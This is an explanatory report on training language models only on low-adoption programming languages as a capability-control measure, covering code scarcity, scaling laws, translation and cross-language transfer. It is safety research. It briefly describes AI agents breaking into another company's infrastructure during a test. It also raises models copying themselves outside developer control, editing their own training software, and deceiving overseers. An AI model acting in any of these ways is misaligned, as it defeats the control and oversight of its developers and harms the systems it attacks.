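# Training AI models on low-adoption programming languages to limit what they can do

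## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to prevent?

Training AI models on low-adoption programming languages is a proposed safety measure. These languages, such as Racket and Gleam, have few users and therefore little public code. A developer would teach a language model (a system that learns to write by learning to predict text) to program only in such languages, and would keep Python, Java, JavaScript, C and other mainstream languages out of its training. The resulting *restricted model* would still read and write English and could still program to some extent. The restriction is meant to make it much less able to harm widely used software.

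The measure is a form of capability control, which limits what a model can do rather than shaping what it is inclined to do. No published experiment seems to have confined a model's training code to low-adoption languages and then measured what the model could do outside them. The closest written proposals concern human languages or other kinds of training data.

The proposal is meant to prevent a model from attacking, copying or modifying ordinary software, whether a user asks it to or it does so unprompted. In July 2026 Democracy Now! reported OpenAI's admission that some of its experimental agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) had broken into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during what was supposed to be a controlled test. A model might also copy itself to a machine outside its developer's control, or edit the programs that train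 and run it, which are ordinary software too. The physicist Max Tegmark had such editing in mind when he put "Don't teach it to code" first on a list of things to avoid with powerful AI, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). His reason was that coding skill helps AI systems build better AI systems. He presented the list as a summary of older conventional wisdom and added that the industry had broken every rule on it.

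### How a model learns to program

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The developer cuts text and code into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that came next more probable. The procedure is the same for prose and code. If the data include many Python functions, each with an English description above it, a model that predicts the functions well has to learn Python's syntax and common libraries, and something about how the description of a task relates to a program that performs it.

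Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They tested the result, Codex, on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem gave the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and automatic tests checked the code the model wrote. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. GPT-3, the general text model that preceded it, solved none, and GPT-J, a smaller model from another group whose training data included 8% GitHub code, solved 11.4%.

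These percentages are pass@1 scores, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt, as judged by running tests. Chen and colleagues estimate the more general pass@k by sampling n programs for each problem, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k programs drawn at random from the n include at least one that passes, and they average it over all problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

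One result from the Codex work favours the proposal, because it suggests that the model's programming skill came from the code it was trained on. The researchers expected a model already trained on English to have an advantage over one that wasn't. It learned faster, but to their surprise it finished no better. They tentatively attributed this to the size of the code dataset, so ordinary text might matter more where code is scarce.

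Developers now train code models on far more than 159 GB. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that modern code models are trained on terabytes of data from hundreds of programming languages and millions of projects. Some languages are represented far more than others. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) counted the public repositories for nine of them in July 2025 and tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the same 227 hard tasks in each language.

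| Class | Public GitHub repositories | pass@1 on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | Python 21,500,000; Java 18,700,000 | about 59–89% |
| Low-resource | R 981,000; Lua 517,000; Haskell 155,000; Julia 81,000; Racket 22,200 | 27–84% |
| No-resource | Gleam 2,900; MoonBit 400 | 0–1% |

A low-resource language is scarce in a model's training data, and a no-resource language is almost absent from it. Both labels depend on the model and when it was trained. The latest training cutoff that Giagnorio and colleagues could establish for their four models was March 2024, before which GitHub held 560 repositories for Gleam and 7 for MoonBit. Those models are well behind the best current ones. For a model restricted to low-adoption languages, the labels would be reversed, and Python would be the no-resource language.

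Esoteric languages are another group, and they are strange by design. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five of them: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. Python has between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many public repositories as these languages. Programming in them still requires the same basic operations as mainstream programming, and a language like Brainfuck can express any computation, but the programs are hard to write.

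### Three versions of the proposal

In the *scarce-code version*, the developer trains the model on ordinary text plus the existing code in one or a few low-adoption languages. This leaves far less code to train on because, by the repository counts above, Python has nearly a thousand times as much as Racket and over seven thousand times as much as Gleam.

In the *translated version*, the developer machine-translates mainstream code into a low-adoption language and trains only on the translation. The model is then trained on roughly as much programming as any other model, but in a language few people use. The developer also needs to translate the libraries, because a program that often calls Python libraries would teach the model a good deal of Python even if the program itself were written in another language.

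The *no-code version* is the limiting case and amounts to Tegmark's rule of no programming data at all. The 13-billion-parameter model in *Introducing talkie* is close to this, because it learned only from text written before 1931, before there was any software. Its makers gave the Codex problems to models of this kind, with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. One success was a very small piece of programming, a function to decode a simple cipher. The prompt included the matching function for encoding, and as The Decoder describes it, the model changed an addition to a subtraction.

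All three versions require the developer to remove mainstream code from more than code files, because web pages, manuals and forum answers also contain a lot of it. When NVIDIA built a corpus of mathematical web documents, it unintentionally collected over 4.3 million documents containing code. Forum answers may be especially instructive because they explain the code they include. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, calls conversations about code usage critical to how models became good at programming. The manuals of low-adoption languages also need cleaning where they explain a feature by comparing it with Python or C.

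*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues, 2022) is the nearest thing to a test of the proposal, and it shows how much such remnants matter. The researchers trained some models on a single language (Python, Java or JavaScript), selecting files by extension and discarding any that did not parse as that language. The models could still write working code in other languages. The researchers hypothesize that this is due to "spillover", because Python files contain pieces of other languages in comments, in quoted strings and in web projects that mix Python with JavaScript. Python-only models did well in Java, while the Java-only and JavaScript-only models scored close to zero in Python, presumably because few Java or JavaScript files contain any Python.

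So a filter by file type would fail. But the near-zero scores are encouraging for the proposal, since they suggest that a model can learn to program in one language and remain almost unable to use another if the data are clean enough. The result may not carry over, though, because the models dated from 2022, had at most 13 billion parameters, and were each trained on an abundant mainstream language rather than a scarce one.

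### Not knowing Python and not being able to program

The proposal rests on two claims that are easy to confuse. The *ignorance claim* is that the restricted model will not know mainstream languages. The *weakness claim* is that it will be worse at programming in any language because it has seen less code.

A model can be ignorant of a language without being weak at programming. The models that Giagnorio and colleagues tested solved most of the hard tasks in Python and Java and almost none in Gleam and MoonBit, so they could obviously program but didn't know those two languages. This ignorance may also be easy to overcome. ITPro reports that researchers at the University of Southern California raised GPT-5's success rate in Idris, an obscure language, from 39% to 96% by telling it when its code was wrong and letting it try again. Such feedback could hardly have helped that much if GPT-5 were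 bad at programming.

Conversely, a model can know some of a programming language but barely be able to program. GPT-3 was not deliberately trained on code, but Chen and colleagues found that it could write simple Python programs from a description, probably because its web text included some Python. It still failed all 164 of their programming problems.

The three versions of the proposal differ in whether they would make the model weak at programming, ignorant of widely used languages, or both. Training on scarce code could do both. Translation largely gives up weakness, because it is meant to preserve the model's skill, so it depends on whether a capable model can be kept from learning Python later. Leaving out all code has the strongest case for doing both, but the resulting model is useless for programming. Weakness is probably the stronger protection, because a manual or a translation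 tool could make up for ignorance much more easily than for lack of skill, but it also takes away more of the model's usefulness to the developer.

### Where the idea comes from

The closest written precedent is about a human language. In *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, a January 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, Variengien (2024) imagines a model for a narrow scientific job such as designing medicines. Its developers would train it on a large scientific corpus translated entirely into Sumerian, a language extinct for some 4,000 years and unrelated to any living one. A weaker "reporter" model would translate its output into English for the human operators, and only when the content was medical research. The scientist model could then not directly persuade its operators to do anything. If it escaped, it would be bad at manipulating people online, and the appearance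 of Sumerian outside the study of ancient texts would reveal its presence.

Hardly any science exists in Sumerian, so the training data would have to be created. Variengien suggests using the surviving laws, literature and administrative records to build a translation system, then using it to translate the modern corpus. His evidence that this could work is a small project that fine-tuned a model to translate Sumerian into English with reasonable quality. He needs translation in the opposite direction, where quality is harder to judge. If Sumerian proved too limited, developers could use Latin or have linguists invent a language. The version of the programming proposal that relies on translation applies the same idea to Python instead of English. Its one real advantage is that developers can check a translated program by running it against tests, which they can't do with a Sumerian chemistry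 paper.

The post justifies the proposal by the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that a system should have only the abilities its job needs. It argues that society can withstand some abilities better than others, and that developers, because they control training, can leave out the ones society withstands poorly. Variengien presents Sumerian to prompt thought about partial layers of protection and does not vouch for the exact scheme.

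One objection is that a model can break into computers without speaking to anyone. Training it on low-adoption programming languages is meant to address this. But the analogy between human and programming languages is weaker than it looks. A Sumerian sentence has no effect on a reader who doesn't know Sumerian, whereas a Racket program runs on any computer with Racket installed and does whatever the same program in Python would have done.

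Other proposals on AI safety forums would leave out a subject instead of a language. One such subject is offensive security: known vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them, the defences built into operating systems, and hacking tools. Defenders of this idea say that most programmers never need this material and that current models learn so slowly from examples that even an imperfect filter would help. Critics answer that a model ignorant of security will write insecure code, which hurried users will put on the internet anyway. A model with no programming data would at least not produce code that only seems to solve the user's problem. In the research literature, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) similarly lists, among long-term measures for Codex, removing libraries from the training data if they speed up hazardous uses. Researchers have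 since tested filtering by subject, including in one study that Christ Church, Oxford describes as embedding safety from the start.

Another candidate is research on AI itself. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a forum post, argues that to deceive its overseers, a model needs to know that it is a model in training, how training works, and what the overseers look for. The author guesses that taking out a few forums and the machine-learning preprints would remove about 80% of this material. Mainstream code is spread across far more sources, as the mathematics corpus shows. Once developers were satisfied that the model was safe, they could fine-tune it on the removed research, and a restricted model could conceivably be taught Python on the same terms.

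Subject filters and language filters also let through different material. In the scarce-code version, a restricted model's training data could still include detailed English explanations of how attackers exploit a memory error in a C program, as long as the pages contained no C code. To remove that knowledge too, a developer would have to add a security filter.

The broadest suggestion on the forums is to remove all programming and hacking data from training, to make it harder for a model to escape. Its proponent expected a superintelligent system to escape anyway, and hoped only to gain more time to stop a less capable one. They saw no realistic way to get this policy adopted, because the ability to code is one of the main commercial reasons for building these models.

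## Can a model learn to program from the little code that exists in a low-adoption language?

A restricted model that learns to program only from the code people have already written in a low-adoption language will probably be a weak programmer. It is hard to say how weak, because most research on scarce training data uses web text, and most research on scarce programming languages uses models also trained on Python.

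### How much code there is

The GitHub repository counts given earlier, from 21.5 million for Python down to 400 for MoonBit, are only a rough guide to how much a model could learn from, because one repository may contain a single short script and another a large application. R is a good example. Python has about 22 times as many repositories as R, but about 200 times as much code in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. *StarCoder* (2023) gives the volume of that data by language, after the removal of duplicates and low-quality files:

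| Language | Gigabytes | Python has this many times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 60.40 | 1 |
| Rust | 9.11 | 7 |
| Scala | 4.69 | 13 |
| OCaml | 1.03 | 59 |
| R | 0.30 | 201 |
| Scheme | 0.20 | 302 |
| Racket | 0.03 | 2,013 |

The Racket figure is too low. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the dataset accidentally leaves out files with Racket's usual extension, .rkt, and that its Racket portion is largely documentation. The paper puts Racket and its parent language, Scheme, at about half a gigabyte combined. The dataset also excludes code without a permissive licence, so a developer willing to use such code could find somewhat more in every language.

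At three to four bytes per token, a typical rate for code, these figures come to 15 to 20 billion tokens for Python, around 300 million for OCaml and perhaps 150 million for Scheme and Racket together. For two of the smallest languages, Giagnorio and colleagues counted tokens directly. Public code that matched the current language versions, plus the official documentation, came to 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. The openly licensed code in *Common Corpus* (2025) comes to 283 billion tokens, ten thousand times the Gleam total. The Stack v2, the largest open dataset for training code models, has around 900 billion, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025).

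A hundred million tokens is very little for a language model. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) calculates that, if each token is used once, a model with about 7 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gives the best result for the computing power. The smallest StarCoder model has a billion. A restricted model would still be large, because it would also learn from ordinary text. That text might make up for some of the missing code, although it gave no lasting benefit to Codex, which had far more code.

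### What the scaling law predicts

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's *loss* to its size and the amount of data it trained on. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes −log p, and the loss is the average over all tokens. The standard formula, named after a model called Chinchilla, is

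L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would still have. It is above zero because some choices are unpredictable, such as whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "sum". The term A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and choose A, B, E, a and b to fit the results. The scarce-code version of the proposal reduces D but not N, so only the last term grows. If D falls by a factor of k, that term grows by a factor of k^b.

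Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted the formula separately for seven mainstream languages. They trained 420 models, with ten sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens for each language. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists the fitted values, from which one can work out the effect of a thousandfold cut in data:

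| Language | Data exponent b | Floor E | Growth of the data term when D falls a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 1.129 | 0.397 | 2,400 times |
| Go | 1.149 | 0.414 | 2,800 times |
| Python | 1.217 | 0.566 | 4,500 times |
| JavaScript | 1.247 | 0.554 | 5,500 times |
| Rust | 1.297 | 0.397 | 7,800 times |
| TypeScript | 1.303 | 0.518 | 8,100 times |
| C# | 1.350 | 0.288 | 11,200 times |

Suppose that training on 64 billion tokens of Python shrinks the data term to 0.001. A very large model would then have a loss of about 0.567, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 57%. With 64 million tokens, the data term would be 4.5 and the loss about 5.0. That corresponds to a probability under 1%, so the model could hardly write a line of code.

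But the formula can't be trusted with so little data. If the data term had started at 0.01 instead of 0.001, the same arithmetic would put the loss above 45, whereas a model that guesses blindly among 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.8. The experiments covered a 32-fold range of data, and the example uses far less than the smallest amount tested. The exponent also depends on what is measured. For a single law covering code generation and translation across all seven languages, Yang and colleagues report an exponent of 0.686, and with that value a thousandfold cut multiplies the data term by only 114. They tested no low-resource languages, which they name as a limitation. The Chinchilla formula also has a more basic problem. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), it fits badly when data are scarce and computing power is plentiful, and a formula in which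 model size and data interact fits better.

So the law supports the claim that scarce data makes a model weaker, but it doesn't give a believable estimate of how much weaker. Scarcity may weaken a model more at code than at prose. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that code needs substantially more additional data than natural language for a comparable reduction in loss.

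A developer can't count on offsetting the shortage by choosing a language that is easy to predict, because easy prediction doesn't guarantee working programs. C# has the lowest floor in the table, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its strict type system and uniform conventions. But *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the largest StarCoder2 model scores 29.2 in C# and 44.2 in JavaScript, although JavaScript's floor is almost twice as high. Standard phrases in a language lower a model's loss without teaching it much about solving problems.

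Models tend to score higher in languages with more training data. Cassano and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted StarCoder's results against each language's share of its training data. The same StarCoder2 model scores 23.6 in D, a little-used relative of C++, and 41.4 in C++. There are exceptions, such as Lua, where it scores 43.8, nearly as high as in JavaScript. All these models learned many languages at once, so their scores in the smaller languages include any benefit from training on the larger ones. A model trained only on D would probably do worse.

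### Training on the same code many times

When code is scarce, a model can be trained on the same code repeatedly. Each pass through the data is called an *epoch*. In the main early study of repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models on web text, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. Repeating data for up to four epochs raised the loss only slightly compared with training on the same amount of new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

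To describe how the benefit fades, they replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. R\* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated data lose their value, and it was about 15 in their experiments. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of new data, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. However long training runs, the total never exceeds 16 times the unique data. On this formula, the 28.3 million Gleam tokens could never be worth more than about 450 million new ones, so repetition would still leave a thousandfold shortage at more than sixtyfold.

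That ceiling is probably too generous for a restricted model. In September 2026, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, reported experiments in which repetition could do real harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same data ended with a higher loss than that single pass, which the formula for D′ does not allow. They measured the cost of repetition as the extra loss compared with training on the same total amount of new text:

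extra loss ≈ 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (epochs − 1) × parameters ÷ unique tokens

The loss is measured in bits per byte of text. When a model with 100 million parameters trains on 500 million unique tokens four times, for a total of 2 billion, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012. If it instead sees 125 million unique tokens sixteen times, the total is the same, but z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29. Cutting the unique data to a quarter makes the extra loss roughly 25 times as large.

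Larger models can train on the same data fewer times before their loss starts to rise. On a fixed billion tokens of web text, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion reached it after about four. Models also tolerate less repetition of code than of prose, apparently because code is more repetitive to begin with. When Chai and Xiong trained small models on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources, all of them improved for at least four epochs. By the sixteenth epoch, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

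A restricted model would have one advantage over the models in these experiments, because it would train on its scarce code alongside large amounts of fresh English text. Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of the training data did about a quarter of the harm their main formula implied. But the repeated and fresh parts came from the same source in those runs, so the result may not hold for Racket mixed with English. Chai and Xiong also trained their models without weight decay, a standard technique that pulls parameters towards zero and so makes a model less likely to memorise its data.

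*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty in its scaling law by about 70%, though past some point repeating the data further still did harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied what a developer can achieve with little data and unlimited computing power, and found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual setting. Combining this with larger models, repeated data and the pooled predictions of several separately trained models gave the same loss as the baseline with 5.17 times less data. That result is for 200 million tokens, about the amount that exists for a language like OCaml or Racket. A developer need not run all the pooled models, since a single model an eighth of the size, trained to imitate them, kept 83% of the benefit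 of pooling.

Newer studies have found further improvements. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports that hiding random parts of the input during training helps even when weight decay is already strong. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports additional gains, on pools of 0.3 to 3 billion tokens, from choosing the batch size well and cutting the text into different sequences at each epoch. Each of these methods weakens the proposal a little, because scarcity offers less protection as developers get better at training models on small datasets. Still, a fivefold gain is small next to a shortage of several hundredfold, and none of these studies tested whether the models could write programs.

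Cassano and colleagues ran that kind of test on real code. They trained the one-billion-parameter StarCoder model for three more epochs on all the Lua, OCaml or Scheme in its original dataset (Scheme stood in for Racket because of the missing files). Its OCaml and Racket scores barely rose, and its Lua score fell. With smaller samples and six epochs, its Lua and OCaml scores barely rose, and its Racket score fell. The experiment shows that more passes over the same code soon stop helping, even in a model that can already program in Python. It doesn't show how much the model would learn from a first pass, because the model had already seen this code during pretraining.

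### Giving scarce languages a larger share

In an ordinary training run, a scarce language has little code and also competes with mainstream languages for the model's limited capacity. Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Programming Language Distribution*, tried to reduce this competition. They built a test system called BabelCode and trained models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters on 14 languages. Some models got the languages in the proportions found on GitHub. The others got a more balanced mix, in which the scarcest languages were repeated up to a set maximum of one to four epochs and the rest of the training budget was divided as evenly as possible among the larger languages. The maximum matters because earlier balancing methods could repeat a very small language thousands of times, which hurts performance.

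Balancing raised scores in the seven scarcer languages by 66.48% on average and lowered them in the seven larger ones by 12.94%. These are relative changes in pass@k, with k set at 100 for writing programs from a description. The loss in the larger languages shrank as the models grew, from 39.70% at 1 billion parameters to 2.47% at 4 billion.

Part of the weakness that ordinary models show in scarce languages comes from competition with Python, which a restricted model would not face. A restricted model might therefore do better in Racket than the scores of ordinary models suggest. But BabelCode's scarce languages included Rust and C#, which are scarce only beside Python or Java, and its models learned them together with seven mainstream languages. Rebalancing also changes only how often a model sees existing code, so a developer who has removed all the mainstream code has little left to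 rebalance.

### Making new code by translation

Developers can also make more code by asking a model to write its own training examples. This works reasonably well in Python, but the model must already be good at the language. When Cassano and colleagues had the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder model write five Racket functions, four had bugs. Two of those four called helper functions that didn't exist.

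Their solution, MultiPL-T, translates Python into the low-adoption language and uses tests to throw out bad translations. They began with the 22.3 million Python functions in StarCoder's source data and kept the 432,361 that had a written description, used only Python's standard library and passed some basic checks. StarCoder then wrote tests for each function, and the researchers kept the 133,168 functions whose tests passed and covered at least 90% of the lines.

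For each of these functions, StarCoder produced 50 candidate translations, or 100 for OCaml, where it failed more often. A conventional program, not a language model, converted the tests into the target language. The researchers kept every translation that passed all its tests and removed near-duplicates. The method works even though StarCoder is bad at Racket, because one correct translation in 50 is enough and running the tests identifies it.

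They did this for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, and got tens of thousands of tested functions for fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the translations outperformed other fine-tuned versions of the same models in all five languages, while the same volume of human-written code had made almost no difference. A StarCoder model produced the translations, but they even improved larger and better Code Llama models with 34 and 70 billion parameters. A translator therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the model that learns from its output.

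A restricted model would need far more than this, because it would have to learn programming itself from the translations. The models that Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned could already program and only had to learn to do it in Racket or OCaml. The 133,168 Python functions average about ten lines each, or roughly 1.4 million lines in all, and they are self-contained, with none of the structure of a large application. Even at this scale, the pipeline needed more than 6 million attempted translations per language. It also showed StarCoder the original Python in a comment above each translation, and a developer who wanted to keep a model from learning Python would have to remove every such comment.

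These are problems of cost and care, though, and they don't look permanent. The translator was an open model from 2023, and current models would need fewer attempts and could handle longer programs. Parallel code already exists on a large scale for mainstream languages. Yang and colleagues trained models on 900 billion tokens of it, with each Python program matched to equivalents in six other languages. Nobody seems to have built anything similar for Racket or Gleam, but a developer who can afford to train a leading model could probably afford to try.

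### The dilemma

If the developer uses only natural code, the shortage limits the model's skill at everything, including the work the developer wants from it. This limit could be severe. Models that were already good at Python solved only about 15% of hard tasks in Gleam and MoonBit after five epochs on the available code and documentation, and a restricted model would start without that Python skill. If the developer uses translated code, the model can learn from as much code as the translation budget allows.

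In principle, the developer could compromise by pooling several low-adoption languages. OCaml, Pascal, R, Racket, Scheme, Prolog and SAS together make up about 3.4 GB of StarCoder's data, one-eighteenth as much as Python alone, and models often gain from learning related languages together. Or the developer could add a limited amount of translated code, measure the model's skill as it improves, and stop at a chosen level.

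Choosing the level of skill is difficult because following a long specification, keeping track of data and finding a bug are necessary both for useful programming and for attacking software. Limiting these skills to a safe level therefore also limits the model's usefulness. There might be a level that is safe and still useful enough for a model that only needs to write short scripts, but it is hard to see where that level would be for a model meant to work as a software engineer.

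Commercial pressure would also push a developer towards more translation. A model trained on scarce natural code would score below its competitors on programming benchmarks, and its developer could fix this with a translation method that Cassano and colleagues published in 2023. A rule that only required training in a low-adoption language would not prevent this. The rule would also have to cap the amount of code or ban translation, and an inspector would need a way to tell translated code from code originally written in Racket.

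A more promising compromise is to translate only the kinds of code the model's job requires, such as numerical routines, and leave out networking and system administration. But most of the protection would then come from the choice of subjects, and a developer could make the same choice with Python code.

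## Does skill learned in one programming language carry over to others?

Some skill carries over. If a model already knows two programming languages, training it in one often improves its work in the other, and it uses much of the same internal machinery for both. Skill transfers far less readily to a language the model has never read. The proposal depends on a restricted model's skill staying in a low-adoption language such as Racket or Gleam. If most of that skill is general, the model would have to learn little more than unfamiliar syntax and libraries to work on ordinary software.

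### What could carry over

This Python function finds the first repeated item in a list:

```python
def first_repeat(items):
    seen = set()
    for x in items:
        if x in seen:
            return x
        seen.add(x)
    return None
```

This Racket function does the same:

```racket
(define (first-repeat items)
  (let loop ([xs items] [seen (set)])
    (cond [(empty? xs) #f]
          [(set-member? seen (first xs)) (first xs)]
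          [else (loop (rest xs) (set-add seen (first xs)))])))
```

Both functions go through the list one item at a time, keep a set of the items they have passed, and stop at the first item already in the set. This algorithm works in any language. The control flow is also the same, and both functions use a set because lookups in a set are fast. Some debugging knowledge carries over too. If a programmer adds each item to the set before checking it, both functions wrongly return the first item of every list.

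Other things don't carry over. Python shows the structure of a program by indentation and Racket by brackets. The Python function changes a single set, while the loop in the Racket function is really a function that calls itself with a new set at each step, which is the usual idiom in Racket. A Racket programmer would also have to learn that Python writes `set-member?` as `in`. A function this short requires only a few such facts, but a program that controls a browser or manages a database could require thousands, because such programs consist largely of calls to libraries.

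Knowledge of types carries over in part. Python and Racket don't normally require the programmer to declare what kind of value a variable holds, so a model trained on Racket would not learn to write Java's declarations, but it would still learn that a program can't add a number to a list.

A restricted model could learn all of the general part from Racket. Whether it could then use that knowledge in Python depends on *cross-language transfer*, which is improvement in one language (the *target*) caused by training on another (the *source*).

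### Learning a task in one language and doing it in another

The broadest study of transfer is now partly of historical interest, because most of its experiments used a model that is tiny by current standards. Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, fine-tuned CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, on one source language at a time and then tested it on up to 41 targets. They made 58 fine-tuned models and ran 1,808 experiments on four tasks. These are the average scores:

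| Task | Fine-tuned on the target language | Fine-tuned on another language | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two programs do the same thing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repair a program with small errors | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Decide whether a program will compile or load | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Name the algorithmic techniques a program uses | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

The repair scores are BLEU scores, which measure how closely the text of the repaired program matches the correct one. The others are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. In every task, models fine-tuned on a language other than the test language scored closer to models fine-tuned on the test language than to models with no fine-tuning.

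But much of this gain probably isn't programming skill. The model presumably scored 0.01 because it had never seen the list of techniques it had to pick labels from, and examples in any language would teach it that list. The results for Brainfuck also suggest this. The model averaged 0.77 at repairing programs in languages with little data after fine-tuning on Brainfuck repairs, compared with 0.75 after fine-tuning on Java. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands and no variable names, so it can hardly have taught the model how to fix Visual Basic. However, a damaged program is nearly identical to the correct one, so a model can get a high BLEU score by copying its input with few changes, which it can learn from any language. Copying doesn't help in deciding whether two programs do the same thing, and on that task Brainfuck was the worst of 20 sources, with an average of 0.55, hardly better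 than no fine-tuning.

Of the six source languages common to all four tasks, Kotlin helped most on average, followed by JavaScript and Java, and C++ helped least. Kotlin's rank surprised the researchers because CodeT5 had seen no Kotlin in pretraining. They suggest that it transfers well because it descends from Java and includes features from many other languages. JavaScript was the best source for target languages with little data.

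None of the four tasks involves writing a program from a description, the skill that matters most for the proposal. Baltaji and colleagues later tested that skill on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They put three solved problems in one language into the prompt and asked for a function in another. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-SFT*, point out that the model often did worse with these examples than with none.

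### Languages that resemble each other

A developer might hope to limit transfer by choosing a language unlike the mainstream ones. Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, measured how much 19 languages resemble each other. They listed 21 features that the languages have in common, such as loops, exception handling and class definitions, and had GPT-4o write 100 short pieces of code for each feature in each language. An embedding model then turned each piece into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers. Averaging these for each language and comparing the averages produced six families:

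- C, C++, Java and Swift
- Rust, JavaScript, Dart, Go, Kotlin and PHP
- Python, Visual Basic and AppleScript
- Ruby and Raku
- Fortran and Pascal
- Haskell and Scala

Go was the most central language, with an average similarity of 0.39 to the others, and Haskell the most distant, with 0.17.

To test whether skill transfers better between similar languages, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder model on 1,500 examples in either Java or Python. They then tested how well it could describe code in English and find code that matches a description, using Kotlin, Swift, Haskell and AppleScript. Scores rose in all four languages, by about 5% to 20%. Kotlin and Swift scores rose more after training on Java, and AppleScript scores rose more after training on Python, as expected from their language families.

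The study by Baltaji and colleagues suggests that Haskell would not be a better choice for a restricted model than Kotlin or Dart, despite the evidence above. Haskell tied with Scala for second place among 20 source languages tested on targets with little data, well ahead of Java and Python. It was also the best source for COBOL in the task of recognising equivalent programs, although the two languages have almost nothing in common. A language can look very different from others and still be a good source, so choosing an unusual one may not give much protection.

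Baltaji and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which source language would work best for a given target language. Across the four tasks, the best predictors were how many keywords and names the two languages' programs had in common. This is a problem for the translated version of the proposal, because a program that translates Python into Racket would normally keep function and variable names and any text in quotation marks. The translated code would then have more in common with Python than code written by Racket programmers does. The developer could replace the names with arbitrary ones, but names like "seen" and "first repeat" help a model connect code with its description in English, so the model would probably become worse at programming in Racket as well.

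### Learning two languages together

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang and colleagues measured transfer during pretraining. For each of seven mainstream languages, they trained a model on two passes through 64 billion tokens of that language. They then trained another model with the second pass replaced by 64 billion tokens of a different language, and checked how well it predicted code in the original language.

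Java gained the most. Replacing the second pass of Java with C# reduced the loss on Java by about a fifth, from 0.903 to 0.718. JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust each reduced it by about 12%, and Python by 6%. The other languages also gained from every language they were paired with, except Python, which gained only from Java. Java reduced the loss on Python by 0.010, while the other five languages increased it by between 0.007 and 0.021. Transfer therefore isn't symmetrical, since Python helped Java and JavaScript more than they helped Python.

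Training on C# improves a model's Java skill more than a second pass over the same Java data does, which is odd because a second pass is normally almost as good as new data. One possible reason is that the researchers' corpus contained many of the same programs in several languages. A model may learn more from seeing an algorithm in both C# and Java than from seeing either version twice. If so, the gains would be smaller with ordinary code, where such pairs are rare.

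In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on a mixture of all seven languages, either in random order or with each Python program next to its translation into another language. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pairing raised the share of Java problems solved from 14.6% to 32.3% but lowered the share of Python problems solved from 34.2% to 26.2%. The average over five languages hardly changed. Pairing also improved translation between languages never paired with each other, such as Java and Go. The researchers suggest that the model used Python as a bridge.

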